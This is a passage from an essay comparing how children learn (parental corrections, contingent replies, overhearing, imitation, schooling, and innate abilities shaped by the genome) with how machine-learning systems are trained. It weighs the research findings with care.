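In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied recordings of young American children talking with their parents. They listed the replies that showed approval, such as "Very good", or disapproval, such as "That's wrong", and checked whether the approval went to the grammatical sentences. They found not "even a shred of evidence" that it did (quoted in Seedhouse, 2010, *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings*). Parents reacted to whether the child had the facts right. When a boy called Adam said that Walt Disney came on Tuesday, his mother told him no because it wasn't true, though his sentence was grammatical. A parent answered "That's right" to the ungrammatical "Mama isn't boy, he a girl".

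Linguists considered this result important because correct examples alone don't tell a child what is incorrect. A girl who says "I eated" and hears her father say "I ate" may conclude that English allows both, as it allows "dreamed" and "dreamt".

E. Mark Gold had proved a stricter version of the point in 1967. Imagine a language whose only sentences are "ba", "baba", "bababa" and so on, either up to some maximum length or without limit. A learner who hears only correct sentences and guesses that there is no limit will never hear anything to contradict the guess, even if the longest sentence has only five "ba"s. A learner who always assumes that the longest sentence heard so far is the maximum will eventually get every limited language right, but will never get the unlimited one right. The first learner could correct the guess if someone said that a string of six "ba"s isn't a sentence. Many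 linguists reasoned that if nobody corrects children this way, children must be born preferring the narrower grammars.

Parents may correct grammar too subtly for Brown and Hanlon's search to detect. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, studied 40 mothers with children aged two to five. They confirmed that mothers' approval did not depend on grammar, but found that mothers repeated two-year-olds' ungrammatical sentences more often than their grammatical ones. Seedhouse reexamined one two-hour transcript of Adam, aged three years and four months. Adam asks "did he took his pencil sharpener?", his mother repeats the question with "take", and a few lines later he says "did he take it?" A parent has to respond to what the child means to keep the conversation going, so the correction is part of the response.

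Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated the children's errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences without errors, and at similar rates for errors in pronunciation, word choice, word endings and sentence structure. The children often repeated the corrected part or said "yeah" before going on. They also objected when the adult had misunderstood them, so they were evidently listening.

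*Negative evidence in language acquisition* (Marcus, 1993) had already argued that such feedback is too unreliable to matter much, since no form of it reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. A child would have to say the same wrong sentence at least 85 times to be reasonably sure from the replies that it was wrong.

A made-up example shows why the number is so large. Suppose a mother repeats 20% of her son's ungrammatical sentences and 12% of his grammatical ones. Each time she repeats a sentence, the odds that it was wrong go up by a factor of 0.20/0.12, or 1.67. Each time she doesn't, they fall by a factor of 0.80/0.88, or 0.91. If the boy keeps producing the same wrong sentence, the odds grow on average by a factor of

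(1.67)^0.2 × (0.91)^0.8 ≈ 1.026

per attempt. Starting from even odds, he needs about 116 attempts to reach 20 to 1.

A child needs far less feedback to spot an error if the signal almost never follows a correct sentence. Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky (2022), in *Of mouses and mans*, searched a large archive of transcripts for irregular plurals such as "mice" and "feet", and found 2,394 uses by 223 children. Parents answered 27.3% of the errors with the correct form, and never changed a correct plural into a wrong one. A child who says "mouses" ten times therefore has about a 96% chance of hearing "mice" in reply at least once, which is enough to show that "mouses" is wrong.

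Part of this neatness comes from how they counted. A parent could "reformulate" a correct plural such as "mice" only by saying "mouses", which adults rarely do unprompted (although they did echo 16.1% of the children's errors). The signal is less clear with whole sentences. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) gives the example of a child who says "He turned the light on" and a parent who replies "Yes, he turned on the light". A child who took every rewording as a correction would stop using a correct sentence.

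It is also unclear that children use the corrections they get. Morgan and colleagues tracked more than 9,000 places where Adam and two other children, Eve and Sarah, used a noun that usually needs "a" or "the". The children left the article out nearly half the time. If a parent's rewording works as a correction, errors should become rarer after it, but over the following weeks, more rewording went with less grammatical speech. This doesn't prove that rewording does harm, since parents may reword most when a child is struggling. The study also weakens Seedhouse's example, because children at this stage often switch between right and wrong forms, and Adam might have said "take" anyway.

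In Waller and colleagues' transcripts, children who had just heard the right plural were twice as likely to repeat their own error as to adopt the correction. Judging from their percentages, though, that comparison is based on only about 50 corrections.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether children learn more from being corrected than from hearing the right form first. Matthew Saxton taught children invented verbs with irregular past tenses, such as "pell" and "pold", and they learned the forms much better when he corrected their attempts than when he supplied the form beforehand. Waller and colleagues used a video-call game closer to ordinary talk, in which three- and four-year-olds counted mice and geese. Children who heard the right plural first and then said it themselves made fewer errors afterwards. Children who tried first and then heard a correction did not, though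 the difference between the groups could have been chance (P = 0.189). In a simpler version, both methods helped, and correction still had no advantage. Correction may have worked so well for Saxton's children because they knew they were there to learn new words.

Ramscar et al. (2013) describe a way children can learn without anyone correcting them. A child who sees several mice and expects to hear "mouses" is surprised to hear "mice", and can learn from the surprise even if the speaker is talking to someone else. Gold's learner could do the same by keeping count. If none of 10,000 sentences is longer than five syllables, a limit of five becomes likely, though never certain, and Gold's proof required certainty. This is self-supervised learning, which is also how the BabyLM models learned their grammar.

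So children do get corrections of a kind and can sometimes use them, but the evidence that they need them to learn grammar is weak.

### Replies that come at the right moment

Adults also respond to children without correcting them. They look up, smile, answer and wait their turn, and several experiments suggest that these responses help babies learn.

In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) worked with nine-month-old Americans, whose hearing was already narrowing to the sounds of English. Mandarin speakers read to the babies and played with them in 12 sessions over four weeks, about five hours in all. A second group had the same sessions in English. The researchers then tested the babies on two Mandarin consonants that differ only in how quickly the sound gets louder at the start. A baby who turned towards the loudspeaker when one consonant changed to the other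 saw a toy bear pounding a drum.

The 10 babies who finished the Mandarin sessions scored 65.7% and the 11 in the English group scored 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies growing up in Taiwan.

Two more groups got the same speakers and materials from a DVD, one with picture and sound, the other with sound only, and showed no measurable learning. They heard more Mandarin than the live group, about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000, so exposure alone was not enough here. Saffran's babies had picked out invented words after two minutes in front of a loudspeaker, but Kuhl and colleagues point out that the Mandarin task was much harder, with tens of thousands of natural syllables from several speakers.

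A person in the room differs from a recording in many ways, most obviously in how well they hold a baby's attention. On a five-point scale, observers rated the babies' attention at 3.53 with the live Mandarin speakers, 2.79 with the video and 1.48 with sound alone. Sarah Roseberry and colleagues later tested whether well-timed replies help children learn when the speaker is not physically present. Toddlers aged two to two and a half learned new verbs from a person on a live video call, but not from a recording of that person talking to another child.

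In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade tested whether the timing of mothers' speech affects what babies learn from it. Mothers of babies aged nine and a half months spoke either just after their baby babbled or at moments unrelated to the babbling. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* adds that some mothers answered with a full vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies who heard well-timed vowels produced more full vowels, and babies who heard well-timed words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Badly timed speech had no such effect. The babies picked up the pattern rather than the particular sounds, much as a baby who heard "dada" might answer "baba".

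The mothers' speech supplied a model to copy as well as a signal, so we can't tell from this how well a signal would work alone. Female zebra finches don't sing, which means their reactions can't give young males a song to copy. In *Female Social Feedback Reveals Non-imitative Mechanisms of Vocal Learning in Zebra Finches* (2019), Samantha Carouso-Peck and Goldstein responded to young males' immature song with a video of a female reacting, for instance by fluffing up her feathers. Other young males saw the video at the same times as the first group, regardless of what they themselves were singing. Both groups sang equally often, but the males who saw the video in response to their own song ended up with better copies of the adult song.

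Accounts of the experiment disagree on what triggered the video. According to Technology Networks' *Psychologists solve mystery of songbird learning*, it played when the young bird's song matched his father's, which would make it a reward for singing well. The Scientist's *Image of the Day* reports that the feedback did not reflect the quality of the song. In that case, the female's reaction may only have kept the bird interested. The finches that practised alone, guided only by their own dopamine, show that a male can learn without an audience, though he seems to learn better with one.

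The signal doesn't have to come from a living thing. In *Did I just do that?*, six-month-olds learned within five minutes that their own voices made coloured shapes appear on a tablet. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, babies aged five to six months made more and more sounds while a display with no person in it imitated them. So babies are quick to notice when something responds to them. Parents add content to the response, and they adjust it. According to Neuroscience News' *Babbling babies' behavior changes parents' speech*, adults use shorter sentences and fewer different words when they reply to babbling than in their other speech to babies.

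These studies measured changes over minutes or weeks, and more practice in that time doesn't necessarily lead to greater skill later. *Maternal behavior influences vocal practice and learning processes* found that bat pups babbled more when their mothers responded, but found no direct link between the mothers' behaviour and how many syllables the pups eventually had.

### Children whom adults rarely address

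Babies don't seem to need prompt replies to learn to talk, since children learn to talk even in communities where adults seldom speak to them. Mothers in the Tseltal Maya villages of southern Mexico carry their babies on their backs for most of the day and seldom talk to them, apart from brief commands such as "don't cry". *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) cites an estimate that Tseltal children under three hear 3.63 minutes of speech an hour addressed to them and 21 minutes addressed to others. In another Mayan community, toddlers heard 55 utterances an hour meant for them, compared with 605 for toddlers in Chicago.

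Foushee and Srinivasan tested 21 Tseltal babies, aged 5 to 15 months, none of whom could walk. Each baby sat on the mother's lap in a felt tent, facing two screens that showed, say, a baby and an ear of corn. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated a sentence she heard through headphones, such as "look at the sheep". For each pair of pictures, the researchers took the share of time the baby looked at a picture when the mother named it, and subtracted the share when she named the other one. They set their results beside those of an earlier study of American babies:

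| Age in months | Tseltal babies | American babies |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 (American: 6–9) | 0.04 | 0.074 |
| 10–13 | 0.13 | 0.055 |
| 14–16 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With 21 babies spread over three age groups, the individual rows mean little, but there is no sign of a large delay.

The babies might still have learned these words from the speech addressed to them, which at 3.63 minutes an hour and 12 waking hours a day comes to about 265 hours a year. So Foushee and Srinivasan also tested the babies on four respectful greetings that Tseltal adults use for older and younger men and women but never for babies. Each baby saw two faces, such as an old woman's and a young man's, while the mother said one of the greetings. On average, the babies looked more at the face that matched the greeting.

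This is the most direct evidence that babies learn words by overhearing, but it is weaker than the first result. Of the 15 babies with enough data, 11 had a positive score, and the average was not statistically significant (P = 0.095). A second analysis, which compared looking before and after the word, gave a very strong result. But it divided looking time into slices of a fiftieth of a second, and neighbouring slices from one baby are hardly separate observations, so it probably overstates the certainty. Tseltal greetings are also loud, frequent and sung out in a distinctive way, which makes them easier to overhear than most words.

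Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson made daylong recordings of ten Tseltal children under three, who babbled, said their first words and began to combine words at about the usual ages. But children can reach these milestones on time with vocabularies of very different sizes. Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that studies reliably link the amount of speech addressed to a child with later vocabulary, and that no study has found such a link for speech the child could overhear. Some of the first link may be genetic, since parents who talk more to their children also pass on their genes.

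*Evidence for infant-directed speech preference is consistent across large-scale, multi-site replication* (Zettersten, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports that babies' preference for the sing-song speech adults use with them is consistent across two large bodies of evidence. *Testing the relationship between preferences for infant directed* (2025) reports that 21 laboratories found no relation between the strength of this preference and vocabulary size at 18 and 24 months. However, the laboratory measure of preference is unreliable from one day to the next, which could hide a real connection.

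Speech addressed to children probably speeds up word learning, but children can learn to talk with very little of it. They do need to hear other people speak, as the deaf children of hearing parents show. But a baby who overhears two neighbours talking gets data without any feedback.

### Asking

Children also seek answers. Katarina Begus and Victoria Southgate found that 16-month-olds pointed at new objects more often when the adult with them had shown she knew what things were called. Louise Goupil and colleagues hid a toy under one of two boxes and made 20-month-olds wait before choosing. Some of the children had learned that they could get help by turning to their parent. These children asked for help more often when they couldn't have known where the toy was, and they made fewer mistakes than children who had not learned to do so.

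Children ask many questions once they can talk. Michelle Chouinard counted the questions of four English-speaking children and found that they asked dozens an hour to get information. An answer such as "that's a heron" is a label in LeCun's sense, and it arrives when the child wants to know. Counting labels per hour therefore understates how much children learn from them. By contrast, an engineer who labels a million photographs at random spends most of the effort on pictures that the network could already classify.

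Customs differ here too. Mary Gauvain and colleagues compared children in four small non-Western communities with American children and found that the non-Western children readily asked for facts but seldom asked why.

### Skills nobody could work out alone

Sutton called learning from elders "a small thing". Patel took the seal-hunting example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) collects cases in which clever, well-equipped people died in places where locals lived comfortably. In one case, Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating plenty of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely.

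Henrich's best case against trial and error is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Just boiling the root is far less work and removes the bitter taste. Someone who did that would feel fine, and the poisoning might take years to appear. Trial and error would therefore reward dropping the extra steps, but a girl who copies her mother keeps them, even if neither knows what they are for.

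Children seem suited to this sort of copying. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a box, and added some pointless taps with a stick. When the box was transparent and anyone could see that the taps did nothing, the chimpanzees left them out but the children mostly kept them in. Children are also poor inventors. Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a straight pipe cleaner to get a small bucket out of a tube. Most under about eight didn't think of bending the wire into a hook, but nearly all could do it after seeing it done.

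Sutton's answer to Patel was that people are animals first. He thinks that anyone who understood how a squirrel learns would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language and culture are a thin layer on top. Sutton and Patel are partly measuring different things. A fox's brain does most of what a hunter's brain does while stalking a seal, such as balancing, judging distance and predicting movement. But the hunter would die without the harpoon, clothing and knowledge of breathing holes that came from other people.

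Dwarkesh Patel later put the disagreement more mildly in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He thinks imitation and reinforcement learning work together, and that a learner can start from what others know and then improve by experience. Nobody alive invented the language they speak or most of the technology in a phone. He adds that cultural learning is not much like supervised learning in machines, since children don't learn mainly by predicting their elders' next word, and he compares the two kinds of learning to birds and planes.

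Imitation is hard to classify as supervised or unsupervised learning. The girl watching her mother gets the right answer from someone who has it, but the mother may be cooking without meaning to teach. In foraging societies, according to a review by Sheina Lew-Levy and colleagues, children pick up most practical skills by watching, playing and joining in, and adults do more deliberate teaching of hard skills such as hunting large animals. Children can therefore learn the answers from a tradition without anyone labeling them. They still need people who have the skill, and a machine that watched only the natural world would not learn how to prepare manioc.

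### Reading and written arithmetic

Children plainly get supervision at school. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, puts compulsory teaching at about 7,600 hours by around age 15, or roughly a tenth of a child's waking life.

Children do not learn to read by exposure in the way they learn to talk. A few work it out for themselves, but most can spend years among signs, packets and picture books without learning to read. Anne Castles, Kathleen Rastle and Kate Nation (2018) explain in *Ending the Reading Wars* that an alphabet represents the individual sounds of speech, which children can talk without ever having to notice. Brian Byrne taught preschoolers to read "fat" and "bat", then showed them "fun" and asked whether it said "fun" or "bun". They could only guess, because they had learned the correct label for each whole word but not the sound that the letter *f* represents.

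The remedy is phonics, the direct teaching of the links between letters and sounds. In 2000 the US National Reading Panel combined 38 studies and found that systematic phonics put children about 0.41 standard deviations ahead of those taught in other ways, enough to move an average pupil to about the 66th percentile. The lead was larger for beginners. Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2020 that this evidence is weaker than its reputation, partly because many of the comparison groups got little or no phonics, whereas ordinary schools teach some. Other reading researchers have defended the panel's conclusion. Bowers doubts that phonics works better than other ways of teaching the writing system, but he does not suggest that children can learn to read without being taught.

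The lessons can be short, because a child who knows the letter sounds can keep learning alone. A boy who sees "lizard" in print for the first time can sound it out, recognise a word he has heard many times, and remember the spelling. David Share called this self-teaching. A few dozen taught rules let the boy read thousands of words, and he can check his answers against the words he knows from speech.

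Arithmetic shows a similar divide. Terezinha Nunes Carraher and colleagues bought fruit from five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil, and asked for the total cost. The children got 98% of these sums right, but only 37% when given the same calculations on paper as bare numbers. In 2025 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported the same gap among many more working children in Kolkata and Delhi, and found that schoolchildren who didn't work in markets did better on written arithmetic than on market problems. Children learned market arithmetic through practice with customers, at the risk of losing money, and written arithmetic only at school. Neither prepared them well for the other.

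Teaching can include guiding pupils as they find things out for themselves. Louis Alfieri and colleagues pooled 164 studies of learning by discovery, mostly of school and laboratory subjects. Pupils who explored without help did worse than pupils who got explicit instruction, by 0.38 standard deviations. Pupils who explored with guidance, such as worked examples, hints or feedback on their attempts, did better than those taught in other ways, by 0.30 standard deviations. In both comparisons, the group that did better had help from a teacher who knew the answer, even when the pupils did most of the work.

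The psychologist David Geary distinguishes abilities that children everywhere acquire, such as speech and a rough sense of quantity, from those that only some cultures have, such as reading and algebra. He expects children to learn the first kind eagerly and quickly, and to need instruction for the second. The distinction is useful, but the two kinds overlap. Every community has words and tools, but children have to learn the particular ones from other people. Exact counting falls in between. The Pirahã of Brazil have no words for exact numbers, and when Michael Frank and colleagues asked them to match the number of objects in a row, they did well when they could see the row but made mistakes when they had to remember it.

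The remark in *Nature* fits the first of Geary's two categories much better than the second. LeCun and colleagues were writing about learning the structure of the world, which people do without lessons. The hope that a machine could reach a human adult's abilities in the same way goes further, because adults learned to read, do algebra and make manioc flour from people who already knew how.

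## What evolution supplies before learning starts

Many animals are competent before they have had much time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt from the start. Citing such cases, Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from brain-wiring rules that evolution has selected and the genome passes on, rather than from supervised or unsupervised learning.

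Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agrees with LeCun that children don't learn mainly from labels. But he thinks learning from unlabelled experience can't be the whole explanation, because a colt can stand when it has hardly seen anything.

Burrowing in deer mice is a good example of inherited behavior. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups still dug burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design in the nest.

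Zador explains why selection would favour this. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species would live long enough to breed, and they would breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too fast for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

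Zador's argument fits humans less well than other animals, and he calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning. He could be right about most animal behaviour even if children learn most of what they know.

### The size of the genome

DNA has four letters, so each of the roughly 3 billion base pairs in the human genome carries two bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the one at the far end of a synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list of its 10¹⁴ synapses would take

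10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of the brain's connections would take up about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is. The real gap is wider because much of the genome is probably not functional. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome, or 60 megabytes, and that part also holds instructions for the rest of the body, including the liver and the bones.

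The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Its genome could easily list them all, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. A mammal's genome has to hold wiring rules instead. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Such rules also allow chance variation in the wiring. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, treats a genome as specifying many possible brains.

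Another of Zador's examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game, which is an instruction to learn. So although the arithmetic shows that the genome can't contain a finished brain, it doesn't show whether the genome contains mostly instincts or mostly a good way of learning, and LeCun could accept all the numbers.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

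Zador calls the mismatch in size the "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it may be useful. A description too short to record every detail has to keep the general patterns, which are more likely to work in new situations.

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave every neuron in an ordinary image classifier a short binary tag, loosely like the molecules that growing nerve cells use to find their partners. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the tags of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced the whole classifier.

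The researchers trained the classifier for a while, then trained the small network to reproduce the classifier's connections as closely as it could. They put that rough copy back into the classifier and repeated the cycle. Then they tested newly generated classifiers that had no training of their own.

On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%, a small network generated a classifier 322 times its size that scored 94% before any training of its own, compared with about 98% after full training. With 1,038-fold compression, the score was still 79%. On colour photographs from ten categories, such as cats and cars, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

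Classifiers with inherited skills started out performing better than those with random connections, but then improved along the same curve, no faster. A classifier that inherited skill at recognizing digits learned to sort pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than one that began with random connections, as though it first had to unlearn the digits.

Compression helped with harder tasks. A classifier learned to read house numbers faster when the small network generated its first two layers, learned from the photographs, than when those layers were copied exactly. The researchers also trained a simulated cheetah to run. With ordinary training, it often moved in odd ways, such as tumbling along on its head. Compressed versions ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger.

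These results show that a short description can encode a skill, but they provide little evidence about how evolution would find that description. The researchers fed what each classifier had learned back into its "genome", which real animals can't do, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The classifiers also learned to recognise digits from tens of thousands of labelled examples.

### Faces

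Human newborns look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth than at the same blobs upside down. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, review evidence that this preference appears within minutes of birth, and that newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025), in *At First Sight*, found the same preference in the eye movements of fetuses from 26 weeks of gestation.

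Researchers disagree about what newborns prefer. Dupoux and colleagues point out that a preference for a dark T on a white background would be enough to explain why newborns favour face-like patterns. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* explains the behaviour by preferences that aren't specific to faces, such as one for shapes with more detail in their wider part. Newborns also prefer triangles and trapezoids with this feature. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that no single property of this kind explains all the results. They recorded neurons in chicks that had never seen a face and found some that responded strongly to the face-like pattern and much less to upside-down or lopsided versions. On either account, newborns start with a preference they did not learn.

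But learning begins very quickly. Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026), in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation*, showed White babies aged two to five days pairs of faces, one adult and one newborn. The babies preferred the adult face when the faces were White and upright, but not when they were Chinese or upside down. This suggests that a few days of seeing their families had already shaped their preferences.

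Two groups tested what happens without any such experience by raising monkeys that saw no faces, and they came to different conclusions. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months. When he later showed them photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces apart. He then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. Soon afterwards, the monkeys were good at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen but had marked difficulty with the other kind.

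Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks to keep the monkeys from seeing faces. The monkeys had toys, company and plenty of handling. Face patches, clusters of brain tissue that respond mainly to faces, develop in normal monkeys over the first five or six months. These three monkeys never formed consistent face patches, although they had regions for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. When they looked freely at pictures containing both faces and hands, they looked more at the hands, while four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces.

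The studies conflict over whether a monkey that has never seen a face prefers to look at one. They don't conflict over face patches, because Sugita tested behaviour and did not scan brains. Arcaro and colleagues re-examined Sugita's figures and found that his deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but neither this difference nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. With so few animals, though, a real preference could easily miss significance.

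Two other differences may explain part of the disagreement. Sugita's animals were Japanese macaques and Arcaro's were rhesus macaques. Arcaro's team also didn't show their monkeys pictures of faces before they were 90 days old, and an inborn preference might have faded by then, as human babies' interest in simple face patterns does. *Face processing in animal models* describes evidence that rhesus monkeys raised without faces have a coarse representation of them at three weeks. Arcaro and colleagues answer that a preference that disappears unless the animal sees faces is hard to distinguish from a learned one.

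Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that a simple face detector may lie below the cortex, where it would direct a baby's gaze while the cortex learned the details. That would reconcile most of the findings. The learning may also have to happen early in life. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that in monkeys raised without seeing faces, the face regions never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys were later shown faces.

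### Objects and numbers

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies inherit a few systems of "core knowledge", covering objects, agents, number and space. Most of her evidence comes from babies' reactions to events that should be impossible. In 1985 she, Renée Baillargeon and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge towards a box. The babies looked longer when the screen swung through the place where the box should have been than when it stopped at the box.

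Critics have long suspected that babies look longer at such events only because the events look unfamiliar. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) tested this by combining 76 studies in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They found that babies look longer both at what is visually new and at what violates an expectation. However, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* notes that several laboratories working together could not reproduce a related finding, that babies prefer characters who help others.

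Even a firm result doesn't show whether infants were born with an expectation or learned it. The youngest babies in Spelke's studies of solid objects were about two and a half months old and had already spent several hundred hours looking at the world. Dupoux and colleagues cite the same experiments as examples of learning by observation. Tests on newborns are more informative. Four-month-olds who see the two ends of a rod moving together behind a block treat them as one rod. Alan Slater and colleagues found that newborns did not, though Eloisa Valenza and colleagues later found that they did if the motion was jerky enough for their immature vision to detect. In the clearest result, Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 sounds, and the babies then looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes.

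One principle that Spelke thinks babies inherit is that parts moving together belong to one object. BabyZWM's designers built in a routine that is much the same. A rule this short would take up almost none of the genome. If it counts as a concept, BabyZWM doesn't support LeCun's claim that "You're not born with these concepts." The chicks that kept expecting hidden objects to stay put, in a world where objects teleported, are more direct evidence against that claim.

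### Practice before the eyes open

Before a mammal opens its eyes, bursts of activity sweep across its retina in waves. Neighbouring cells fire together as a wave passes, and cells deeper in the brain strengthen connections that are active together, so signals from neighbouring points on the retina end up side by side in the brain. Xinxin Ge and colleagues found in 2021 that, for a short period, the waves in newborn mice move the way a scene would flow past a mouse walking forwards. Disrupting this pattern altered the development of neurons that detect the direction of motion.

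May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva (2025), in *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction*, tested whether such waves could help a network. According to Bernstein Network's *How artificial intelligence can learn from mice* (2025), some networks trained first on recordings of a mouse's retinal waves and then on an animated film of what a mouse sees as it runs down a patterned corridor, while others trained only on the film. The networks had to predict how the patterns on the walls would change. Those that started with the waves learned faster and predicted better, even when the researchers gave them less time on the film so that every network had the same total training. They also kept their advantage on real footage from a camera on a roaming cat.

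*Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) found that training an image network on retinal waves without labels made it better at recognising things that had shifted position.

The brain learns from retinal waves without labels, but the genome provides the data, so the waves don't fit the usual division between inherited and learned. *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* (Albert, Schnabel and Field, 2008) calls this "innate learning" and suggests that the brain learns from the waves in much the same way as it later learns from sight. The genome is too small to list every connection, but it can still generate simple patterns for the brain to learn from.

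### Grammar

Linguists have argued longest about inheritance. Noam Chomsky claimed that children must inherit much of their knowledge of how grammar works, because the speech they hear is too poor a source. The usual example of this "poverty of the stimulus" is how English forms questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A child could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the man who tall is happy?" The argument then runs as follows:

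1. Children come to follow the main-clause rule.
2. Nearly everything they hear fits both rules.
3. Nobody reliably tells them which sentences are wrong.
4. If they had no preference between the rules, some children would choose the wrong one and make the errors it predicts.
5. Children don't make those errors.
6. So they prefer the right kind of rule before they have evidence for it, and this preference is inherited and specific to language.

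Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested the fifth premise in 1987 by having three- to five-year-olds ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions, such as whether the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy. The children made many mistakes, such as adding an extra "is", but never made the predicted error.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed the second premise in 2002, arguing that questions which settle the matter are not especially rare. Julie Legate and Charles Yang then searched transcripts of parents' speech and found that such questions made up fewer than one in a thousand, which they thought was too few. But if a child heard 487 utterances an hour for 12 hours a day, a third of them questions, and one question in 2,000 were decisive, the child would still hear about one decisive question a day, which may or may not be enough depending on the learner.

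The evidence on parents' corrections showed that the third premise is partly true, but a child who predicts what people will say can learn from the absence of phrases the child expected.

The last step is the weakest. In 2011 Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier gave a statistical learner ordinary speech addressed to a child and a choice of grammars, some of which treated sentences as flat strings and some as phrases within phrases. The learner preferred a grammar with phrases because it described the speech more compactly. With that grammar, it could handle the decisive questions without having encountered any. Perfors and her colleagues had to include grammars of that kind among the options, so something was built in, but the learner chose among them by a general preference for compact descriptions, which would be useful beyond language. But the small GPT-2 models barely beat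 chance on questions of this sort, so not every learner will find the rule.

Better evidence for an inherited contribution comes from children who had almost no language to copy. Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues studied deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign with them. The children invented their own gesture systems. Those in the United States and Taiwan ordered their gestures in similar ways, and the order did not match their mothers' gestures. Something in the children supplied the structure, though it could be a general way of thinking about events rather than a grammar.

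### Whether evolution counts as supervision

If inheritance does this much, a child's learning seems less efficient, because evolution has already used a great deal of experience. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning across generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. In this view, animals learn in two loops, one in which selection adjusts the genome and one in which each individual learns during its life. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both. Zador therefore suggests that engineers could almost as accurately call their method "supervised evolution", and he counts the lives of quadrillions of animals as the data behind an animal's instincts.

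Selection is a signal of success, but a very coarse one. Dupoux and colleagues, who want to build machines with the same two loops, point out that a lifetime gives the outer loop, evolution, only one data point. A young mouse may die because it dug a poor burrow, met an owl or caught a virus, and its death counts the same in each case. Unlike a label, selection never indicates what the right wiring would have been.

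The signal also carries little information. In the simplest models, if half of each generation breeds and inheritance alone determines which half, selection supplies about one bit per generation. Robert Worden calculated in 1995 that the genetic designs of human and chimpanzee brains can differ by at most 5 kilobytes, which he thought too little for an inherited grammar unless it relied heavily on abilities that earlier primates already had. David MacKay later showed that sexual reproduction can greatly speed up selection by mixing genes, so Worden's limit may be too strict.

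A child inherits at most 750 megabytes of genetic information, which is a reason to doubt that evolution resembles pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. Pretraining passes on every weight in the model. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which at the usual two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome. A child's inheritance is closer to what engineers decide before training begins: the design of the network, its starting state, and the order in which it will learn things. Retinal waves, which happen within one animal's life, are a better match for pretraining.

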